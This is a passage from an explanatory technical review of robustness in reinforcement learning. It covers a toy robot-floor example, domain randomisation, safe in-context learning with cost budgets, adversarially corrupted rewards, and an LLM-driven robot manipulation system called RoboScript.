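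Suppose the robot has trained only on dry and icy floors and comes to an oily one. The oily floor feels dry when the robot tests it. Running on it returns −30, and walking still returns 4.

| Policy | Dry floor | Icy floor | Oily floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 10 | −10 | −30 |
| Walk | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Test first | 9 | 3 | −31 |
| Posterior sampling | 8.8 | −7.2 | −23.2 |

Testing first has the highest average return on the training floors and the lowest on oil. On oil, the test raises the robot's belief in a dry floor from 0.8 to 1, making it more confident in a wrong answer. Further evidence cannot correct an exact Bayesian agent, because Bayes' rule can never raise its prior probability of 0 for oil. A learned encoder has no such hard zero, but nothing in its training prepares it to respond sensibly to oil either.

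The walking policy does well on oil, with a return of 4, although its guarantee covered only dry and icy floors. It does well because running happens to earn a low return on oil, as it does on ice.

Memory limits the damage if the robot stays on the same floor. Suppose it gets −31 in the first episode, judges that return to be closer to what it would get on ice than on a dry floor, and walks from then on. Its average over five episodes is −3, while a robot without memory that always runs gets −30 every time.

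Including oily floors in training doesn't necessarily help. If 5% of floors are oily and 75% are dry, testing first still has the highest average return, at 5.8 against 4 for both running and walking. But it gets −31 on every oily floor. Walking has the highest average only when more than 9.5% of floors are oily. A policy trained on the worst 20% of outcomes, as in EPOpt, would walk even if only 5% of floors were oily.

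A cautious policy can fail just as badly. Suppose another floor has a thin crust over mud, which holds a running robot but gives way under a walking one. Running returns 10 and walking returns −20. The crust also feels dry, so the robot that tests first then runs and gets 9, while the cautious walker does worst. Walking was the safe choice only because it had no large penalty on either training floor. If the robot knows that the floor is either oil or crust but can't tell which, the highest average return it can guarantee is −8.75, by running in 37.5% of episodes.

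Published tests show milder versions of these failures. RAPO's return declined modestly outside its training range, SIRSA's fell as the true parameters moved away from its starting set, and every method that Packer and colleagues compared succeeded less often when extrapolating than when interpolating.

### A wider training range

The obvious remedy is to randomise more widely, so that fewer environments lie outside the training range. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 18 simulated control tasks with three algorithms: PPO, which learns only from fresh experience; SAC, which reuses old data; and TD-MPC2, which learns a model of the dynamics and plans with it.

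They trained each algorithm with no randomisation and with four increasingly wide ranges, varying mass, damping, motor strength, friction and limb length together. They tested every policy in two fixed sets of 15 environments, one near the normal physics and one shifted away from it. The table gives the multipliers for three of the five parameters.

| Setting | Mass | Friction | Limb length |
|---|---|---|---|
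| Narrow training | 0.85–1.15 | 0.70–1.30 | 0.95–1.05 |
| Moderate training | 0.80–1.20 | 0.60–1.40 | 0.90–1.10 |
| Broad training | 0.70–1.30 | 0.50–1.50 | 0.85–1.15 |
| Extensive training | 0.50–1.80 | 0.30–2.00 | 0.80–1.20 |
| Test near normal | 0.85–1.15 | 0.70–1.30 | 0.95–1.05 |
| Shifted test | 0.70–0.85 or 1.15–1.30 | 0.50–0.70 or 1.30–1.50 | 0.85–0.95 or 1.05–1.15 |

The shifted test lies entirely within the broad and extensive training ranges and entirely outside the narrow one. Yet policies with broad or extensive training did not consistently beat those with narrow or moderate training. On a task where a robot finger spins an object, narrow training did well in the shifted test with all three algorithms. Near the normal physics, narrow randomisation often beat no randomisation, and widening the range could reduce the gain.

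Hamed and colleagues explain this as a trade-off, since a wider range makes the learning problem harder and spreads the experience more thinly. If the five parameters vary independently, only about 3% of the environments in broad training, and about 0.2% in extensive training, lie in the shifted bands for all five. In their standard form, these algorithms also choose actions from the current state alone, so one rule has to work for every body in the range.

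No algorithm benefited from randomisation more consistently than the others. The transfer scores come from the best training run of each configuration, which probably favours configurations whose runs varied a lot.

In Hamed and colleagues' experiments, SAC and TD-MPC2 generally needed fewer simulated steps than PPO, but PPO often reached a good policy in less time. PPO ran 2,048 copies of the simulator in parallel, while the other two each ran one. The result therefore compares common set-ups rather than the algorithms themselves, and they suggest parallel versions of SAC and TD-MPC2 as an extension.

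### Task parameters that change during training episodes

Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Dynamic Context Scheduling*, change the task parameter within each simulated training episode, for example along a sine wave, as a random walk or in sudden jumps. Every test uses a fixed value, so the method trains policies for ordinary zero-shot generalisation.

They trained PPO agents on three tasks: balancing a pole of varying length, walking on two legs with an off-centre payload, and driving a car from camera images with a payload that shifts sideways. Only some agents received the current parameter as an input. The table gives the average of the middle half of the scores, over test values inside and outside the training range.

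| Training | Pole balancing | Walking | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed within episodes, parameter visible | 429 | 31 | −86 |
| Fixed within episodes, parameter hidden | 410 | 92 | 104 |
| Best schedule, parameter visible | 468 | 151 | −35 |
| Best schedule, parameter hidden | 463 | 131 | 592 |

In pole balancing, most of the difference came from poles longer than those in training. Agents trained with fixed parameters did well on them early in training, then got worse as they specialised. Changing the length during episodes largely prevented this decline.

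Mráz and Biedenkapp expected that changing parameters would lead agents to visit more varied states. To check, they divided the pole task's states into 20,736 cells. Every training method visited between 6.5% and 6.9% of the cells, with no significant differences, so wider exploration does not explain the gains. They attribute the gains to the richer sequence of states and parameters that the agent experiences.

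The simpler explanation is that the scheduled agents saw more parameter values. Fixed-parameter training used only a few, such as three payload positions for the walker, while a sine schedule also covers the values in between. The best schedule was also chosen from many by its score on the same test values, then compared with a single fixed baseline. That selection could easily account for the pole result, but less easily for the driving result, which is larger.

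### When old evidence goes out of date

An agent that relies on its history can act on outdated information if the parameter changes after deployment. Suppose the robot tests a floor, finds it dry and comes back ten hours later, and that a dry floor has a 5% chance of icing over each hour and then stays icy. The probability that the floor is still dry is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6. Running now has an average return of 2, walking 4 and testing again 6.6, but a robot that trusts the old reading will still run.

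Run and Ding make this the central problem of in-context learning in changing environments. In a stationary task, a longer history is simply more evidence. If the environment changes, some of that history becomes misleading, and the agent has to work out which parts still apply. They define the value of each item in the history as

value = E[return with the item] − E[return without it]

In the example, a robot that relies on the dry reading scores 1 point more if the floor is still dry, because it gets 10 by running instead of 9 by testing first. If the floor has iced over, it scores 13 points less, because it gets −10 instead of 3.

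By this definition, age alone does not make evidence invalid. An old record of ice becomes useful again next winter, while a recent success may mislead the agent if the goal has just moved. A rule that always favours recent transitions would discard the ice record and keep the recent success.

Run and Ding also argue that the usual tests of in-context learning do not measure adaptation to change. Most experiments test new tasks that stay fixed, or check that returns improve as the history grows. Two agents can have the same average return even if one recovers immediately after a change and the other fails badly but makes up the loss in stable periods. Run and Ding recommend reporting the speed of recovery, the effect of deliberately outdated history, and performance when an old environment comes back.

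### Task diversity and the general solution

A transformer that has learned a general rule for using evidence could in principle handle tasks far from its training tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied when this happens. They used regression, which involves no actions or exploration. The transformer reads up to 50 pairs (x, y), where y = w · x and w is a hidden list of ten weights, and predicts y for a new x.

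Each w is a point on a sphere. The training tasks came from a cap around one pole, and the angle φ from the pole to the cap's edge determined how diverse they were. With φ = 180°, the cap covers the whole sphere.

- **Below about 120°**, the transformer learned a specialised solution. It predicted well for new tasks inside the cap and badly outside it.
- **Above about 120°**, it predicted almost equally well everywhere, even for tasks near the opposite pole, far from any training task.

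The switch came at about 135° when the y values were noisy and at 135° in a classification version. Changing the number of weights or the depth of the transformer did not move it. The training tasks also had to be numerous as well as diverse, because models trained on only a few distinct tasks failed even on new tasks inside the cap.

With only a few examples, the specialised solution beat least squares, the standard general-purpose method, because it had learned which weights to expect. Beyond the threshold, the transformer behaved much like least squares and lost that advantage.

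The general solution shows that a transformer is not always limited by its training prior. An exact Bayesian predictor trained on the cap would always choose a w inside it, because its prior rules out any other w, just as the robot's prior rules out oil. The transformers did better outside the cap because they did not fit the Bayesian solution exactly.

However, the threshold is high. A cap of 120° covers 75% of a sphere in three dimensions and about 94% in ten, so in ten dimensions the model generalises only to the remaining 6% or so. Every task also follows the same rule, y = w · x. Goddard and colleagues cite earlier work in which transformers largely failed when the relationship between the examples and the answer changed between training and testing. Oil is a change of this kind, since the test result no longer predicts what running will return.

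### Safe in-context learning

An agent can do harm while it learns a new environment by trial and error. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, add a cost signal and a budget. The agent should maximise its return over many episodes while keeping the expected cost of every episode within the budget. In one of their tests, an agent crosses a 9 × 9 room with a hidden goal and 25 hidden obstacles, and each step onto an obstacle costs 1.

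Their method, SCARED, trains a transformer with reinforcement learning, much as AMAGO does, and gives it the remaining budget as an input. Training maximises

total return − λ × sum over episodes of max(expected cost − budget, 0)

The penalty weight λ rises while the highest-cost episode is over budget. The cut-off at zero stops episodes under budget from offsetting those over it. With a budget of 5, two episodes with costs of 2 and 8 give a penalty of 3λ, not 0. Moeini and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, any policy these updates settle on is the best one within the budget, but not that training reaches such a policy.

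During training, goals and obstacles were mostly near the centre of the room, and in the tests they were mostly near the edges. This shift is milder than it sounds, because edge layouts were rare in training but not absent. With the paper's settings, a corner square was about 17 times less likely than the centre square to hold an obstacle. In these tests, SCARED's returns rose and its costs fell as its history grew, and it took more risks when given a larger budget.

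The baselines included a safe version of Algorithm Distillation, which imitates the learning histories of an agent that trains under a cost limit. It adapted more slowly than SCARED in the room and did poorly on harder tasks. A variant that needs fewer resources replaces the learning histories with an expert's trajectories plus noise, and it failed to adapt to the shifted layouts at all. Moeini and colleagues attribute this failure to the lack of varied behaviour in such data. An expert that already knows where the obstacles are never has to search for them, and the noise does not show how to search while keeping the cost low.

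Two later methods add an explicit check on the trained policy's actions. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, train several networks to predict the future cost of each action and use the highest prediction. For discrete actions, the check multiplies each action's probability by

exp(−max(predicted future cost − remaining budget, 0))

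and rescales the results. An action with a predicted cost of 8 and a remaining budget of 5 keeps about 5% of its original weight. After a short history, the shielded policy had a higher return than a strong baseline in four of five tests, and an equal or lower cost in all five. The shield would not have saved the robot on oil, because its cost predictions come from the same training tasks. It would have predicted a low cost for running on a floor that felt dry.

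The other method responds to costs as they occur. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) also replaces the training data, using a scripted teacher that searches for the hidden goal while the budget allows, then switches to an expert policy. The transformer therefore trains on examples of careful search. At test time, the method penalises actions with a high predicted immediate cost. The penalty starts at zero, rises after each episode that goes over budget and falls after each one that stays under.

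Compared with safe Algorithm Distillation trained on the same data, the penalised version had a lower average cost in all five environments and a lower final return in four. A lower average cost did not always mean fewer or smaller overspends. On a simulated four-legged robot, the penalised policy went over budget in 18% of episodes, compared with 36% for safe Algorithm Distillation, but by about 12 each time instead of 6, so the average overspend across all episodes was the same. On a simulated runner, it went over budget more often than safe Algorithm Distillation. Neither method guarantees that an agent stays within its budget.

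### Corrupted rewards and disturbed dynamics

The history itself can be wrong if a sensor fails or someone tampers with the rewards. In the earlier bandit with two equally likely tasks, the left lever gives a reward with probability 0.8 in task A and 0.2 in task B. If the left lever gives three rewards in a row, an agent that learned from clean data assigns task A a probability of 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³), or 98.5%. An attacker who fakes three rewards in task B can therefore make the agent almost certain that it is in task A.

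Adversarial pretraining combines in-context learning with the recipe of RARL. Training alternates between two steps:

1. An attacker learns to corrupt the transformer's rewards, within a limit, so as to lower the return that it really earns.
2. The transformer learns to predict the truly best action from the corrupted histories.

If the attacks amount to flipping a quarter of the rewards at random, the left lever appears to pay with probability 0.65 in task A and 0.35 in task B. Three payouts in a row should then raise the probability of task A only to 86%. The transformer learns to require more evidence, which makes it more robust to the attacks but slower to learn when the rewards are clean.

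The limit on the attacker acts as the uncertainty set, so the protection covers only attacks within that limit, as with any worst-case method. At a flip rate of one half, the left lever appears to give a reward half the time in both tasks, so the agent cannot tell them apart from any history. The task parameter is then non-identifiable in the sense of Xie and colleagues, and the agent can only choose the safest action.

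The same method works for disturbed dynamics if the attacker pushes the robot instead of changing its rewards. If the attacker chooses one disturbance, such as a steady side wind, and keeps it for the episode, the transformer can infer it from the history and compensate. Memory doesn't help if the attacker can choose a new disturbance at every step, just as with a rectangular uncertainty set. Run and Ding still list corrupted histories among the open problems for in-context methods.

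### RoboScript: rehearsal in a simulator

All the policies so far encode their skills in weights that come from training on similar tasks. RoboScript, which Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026) introduced in *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation*, instead has a general language model control a two-armed robot, with no training on robot data. The model calls tools for grasping, placing and locating objects, and keeps written notes on how to do each task:

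1. The model studies one recorded demonstration and practises in the same simulated scene until it succeeds repeatedly.
2. It rehearses in new training scenes. After a failure, a second copy of the model revises the notes, and the system keeps the revision only if it makes that scene succeed.
3. The system freezes the notes, after a filter has rejected any that contain coordinates or identify a particular scene.
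4. The model does the task in new scenes, using the notes, its cameras and the robot's own sensors.

This is zero-shot only in a loose sense, because the model practises each task before the test, although its weights stay frozen. On the 50 tasks of RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots, the version with GPT-6.1-Sol succeeded in 83.4% of episodes. The best of the trained policies, 4D-WAM, learned from 50 demonstrations per task and succeeded in 61.7%.

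| Method | Demonstrations per task | Clean scenes | Randomised scenes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboScript | 1 | 83.6% | 83.2% | 83.4% |
| 4D-WAM | 50 | 81.5% | 41.8% | 61.7% |
| π0.5 | 50 | 70.7% | 46.0% | 58.4% |

Almost the whole lead comes from the randomised scenes, which have different textures, lighting and table heights, and extra objects. All the trained policies in the comparison had learned from clean scenes only, and Fang and colleagues left out policies trained on randomised data. The result therefore shows that written notes still work after a change in appearance that makes a policy trained without randomisation fail, but not that they outperform a policy trained with it. RoboScript also ran only 10 episodes per task in each setting, against 100 for the trained policies, though the gap is far too large to be chance.

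Fang and colleagues measured the contribution of rehearsal on ten of the tasks, with the same scenes for each version.

| What the model had | Success |
|---|---|
| The instruction only | 68.0% |
| The demonstration in its prompt | 67.5% |
| Notes from the demonstration, without practice | 69.0% |
| Notes from the demonstration, with practice in the simulator | 78.5% |

The demonstration alone added almost nothing, and practice raised success by about ten points. Practice without a demonstration was worse than no practice, with a success rate of 56.5% and two tasks that never succeeded. The demonstration seems to give the model a working attempt, which the simulator then helps it correct. Most of the success rate, however, comes from the language model and its tools. Letting the model retry after a failed action mattered as much as practice, since success fell to 69.0% without retries.

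The gain from practice is statistically solid within this comparison, but results varied between sessions. When Fang and colleagues rebuilt the notes from scratch, the full method scored 86.0% on the same ten tasks. They warn that the quality of the model service can shift scores by several points.

Rehearsal and testing used the same simulator, so the benchmark barely tests changes in physics. The notes record what to grasp and in which order, and they could fail on an unexpectedly slippery surface, as the robot that tests first fails on oil. The evidence from outside the simulator comes from a trial on a real robot with different arms. After an adapter converted the notes, the robot succeeded in 30 of 40 attempts over four tasks, ranging from 10 out of 10 at pressing a bell to 6 out of 10 at stacking bowls. Most failures came from a misaligned gripper or errors in the depth camera.

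With GPT-6.1-Sol, the method cost $1,911 to learn all 50 tasks and run the 1,000 test episodes. Most of that went to the test episodes, each of which took about 55 calls to the model. With a smaller model, GPT-5.6-Luna, the method cost $308 and succeeded in 77.9% of episodes.
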